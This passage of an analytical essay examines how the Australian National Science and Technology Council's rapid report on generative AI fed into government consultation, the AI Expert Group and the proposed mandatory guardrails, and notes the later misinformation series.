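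Despite these slips, the report correctly warned that the companies had not disclosed important information about their models, including what data they had trained them on. Six months later Foley, the official who had been responsible for delivering the report, told a meeting of engineering academies that nobody knows how ChatGPT works "but the inputs are known, and the instructions are known", in a speech that her office published (Foley, in *Building trust in AI*). She may have meant only that the public knew in general terms what kind of text goes into such a model. Taken literally, though, the statement was wrong, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data.

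### Evidence in public, advice in private

As is typical of RRI reports, this one makes no recommendations. It lists areas that need attention but does not propose a law, a program or funding.

The rule saved time and left the choice of policy to ministers, who have to answer for it. But a list of areas for attention is of limited use to a minister deciding whether to legislate, spend or wait. The report does not explain how governments should respond, which Husic had told the National Press Club he wanted to know.

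The Council could do so in the separate advice that Foley says went to the government with each report. None of that advice appears to be public. The recent entries on the Office of the Chief Scientist's publications page include no Council advice, and the communiqué from the March 2023 meeting does not give the members' conclusions.

The advice could therefore have been a detailed set of proposals or a one-page covering letter. Advisers may be more candid when their advice is confidential, but nobody outside government can then compare what the Council suggested with what ministers did, or tell whether Husic ever got the help he had described. The obvious way to find out would be a freedom of information request, which is how Capital Brief obtained the industry department's emails.

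The rule did not stop the people who wrote the report from giving their opinions elsewhere. When the government opened a public consultation on AI in June 2023, ADM+S made a submission on the legal and regulatory challenges. The people named on it include Julian Thomas, one of the report's four lead authors, and Christine Parker and Aaron Snoswell, who had contributed to the report. There they could argue publicly for particular policies, but they had to compete for attention with everyone else who made a submission.

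### The discussion paper

The Council's report was released with a discussion paper from the industry department, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. According to Husic's announcement, *Safe and responsible AI*, the discussion paper looked at existing rules in Australia and overseas, identified possible gaps and proposed several options for filling them. The Council's report assessed risks and opportunities, "providing a scientific basis for discussions about the way forward". The department therefore proposed the options for a government response, and the experts supplied background.

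Others described the connection similarly. The law firm HSF Kramer said in a June briefing, *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023), that the discussion paper "builds upon" the report, and in November it described the paper as "informed by" the report (HSF Kramer, 2023). Burgess's comment to ADM+S about having helped inform the government's approach also covered the consultation.

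These statements are good evidence that the department used the report in some way, but weaker evidence that the report changed anything. "Informed by" could mean that officials took their whole account of the risks from the report, or only that they cited it in the introduction. Burgess also had an interest in believing that her work had mattered, and Husic in presenting his policy as scientific.

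One argument in the discussion paper resembles a finding of the report. In a passage that iTnews quoted, the department wrote that Australia is "a relatively small, open economy" and that its rules should fit with those of other countries, partly because they affect its ability to use AI systems "supplied on a global scale". Bell and colleagues had found that the models and computing power were mostly abroad, which is a reason to worry about rules that foreign suppliers might not bother to meet. But Australian officials make the same argument about many imported products, so the department could easily have made it without the report.

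The May 2023 federal budget is even weaker evidence that the report influenced government decisions. Husic's announcement also mentioned that this budget included $41 million for the National AI Centre and a program to help small and medium businesses adopt AI responsibly. Ministers had received the report before the budget came out, though the public could not yet read it, so it could have influenced the spending. But Husic did not connect the two, and budget proposals usually take months to prepare.

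### How others received it

The opposition welcomed the report the day it was published. The Coalition's joint media release, *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023), called AI the most significant technology development since the internet. The Coalition accepted that government would probably have a role in mitigating the risks, but complained that public commentary focused too much on them and too little on the benefits. Both sides of Parliament would have found it harder to welcome a report that recommended a new law.

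The strongest objection came from people who thought the government had underestimated the risks. GAP, a campaign group concerned with humanity's long-term future, wrote on its page *Safe and Responsible AI* that the government's papers had left it worried that ministers might be disregarding existential and catastrophic risks "in pursuit of economic benefit". It made a submission asking the government to acknowledge those risks.

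The criticism of motive is unfair, because the report dealt at length with risks and had no economic program to promote. The criticism of coverage is better founded. The Council had asked about risks up to ten years ahead, and some prominent AI researchers already thought extreme outcomes were possible on roughly that timescale. The report could have set out the arguments for and against in a page, without endorsing either side. The subject may have seemed too speculative for an evidence summary. But the report also described forecasting a decade ahead as almost impossible, and such uncertainty is a reason to describe the worst cases as well as the likely ones.

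### From consultation to expert group

The consultation ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023 and drew more than 500 submissions, according to HSF Kramer. The government said in its January 2024 reply, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, that it was considering mandatory guardrails, or binding requirements on those who develop or use AI. In the meantime, it would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and on options for labelling and watermarking AI-generated material. It also promised an expert body to help develop the guardrails.

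Husic announced that body, the Artificial Intelligence Expert Group, in February 2024. Its 12 members were to advise the industry department on the transparency, testing and accountability of AI, according to the technology news outlet FST. The group first met on 2 February and was to last until 30 June.

Four of the 12 had worked on the generative AI report. Nicolas Suzor and Kimberlee Weatherall, both of ADM+S, had contributed to it. Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute, and Toby Walsh, who had co-chaired ACOLA's 2019 study, had reviewed it. None of the four lead authors joined.

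The four contributors who made up a third of the group were all well known before 2023. Suzor had also written for the 2019 study, and Weatherall was a senior academic lawyer working on the questions the group was to consider. A minister looking for Australian experts on AI and law would probably have found them without the report. It may still have helped them, since Husic's department could see from the list of contributors who was willing to work for government at short notice. The absence of the lead authors from the group is some evidence that the appointments were not a reward for the report, although some of them may have been asked and declined.

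The overlap gave the report a second route into policy, because four people who knew its evidence were now advising on mandatory rules. In this role they could make recommendations, which they could not do in the report. How much they drew on the report is unknown. By then they also had another year of research and several hundred consultation submissions to work from.

Later in 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings in a paper also called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The paper's published description says that consultations had shown the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses". It does not mention the Council. The generative AI report helped to start the process that led to the proposals, but nothing public shows that the government proposed guardrails because of it.

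Foley gave the report little prominence afterwards. In her October 2023 speech, she mentioned the discussion paper and the number of submissions, but not the report released alongside it. Her account of her four years in office does not describe any effect of the report, though it describes at some length her part in the National Quantum Strategy, which she led. Her term ended on 31 December 2024, and Husic left the portfolio on 12 May 2025, so neither of the two people most closely associated with the request is still in a position to use the report.

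### The rapid format after Foley

Tony Haymet succeeded Foley as Chief Scientist. Since she left, the only Council release on the Office of the Chief Scientist's publications page is a series on misinformation. CAMD's *Information resilience* (2026), a notice from Australasia's museum directors, dates the series to 2 April 2026. It consists of a synthesis and four supporting reports, none of them labelled rapid.

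The Council commissioned the series in 2024, according to the synthesis report, the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Information resilience* (2026). Publication therefore came between 15 and 27 months after the commission. Foley had expected the work to finish in 2025. The Council itself also appears to have chosen the question of what makes people susceptible to believing misinformation and what makes them resilient. It accepted that regulation might be needed, but noted that a fast-moving technology is hard to restrain by law and decided to study resilience instead.

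The synthesis was produced at a different pace but was still cautious about recommendations. The Office of the Chief Scientist wrote that a comprehensive approach to information skills across all ages "is likely needed" and that public health campaigns "could be an effective tool", but did not propose that any minister fund either. Council members had discussed misinformation, among other subjects, after Bell's presentation in March 2023, so the series may have resulted partly from that meeting, although the synthesis does not trace the series back that far.

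The generative AI report therefore seems to be the last RRI report published by the Council, although the Council may have produced others for ministers only.
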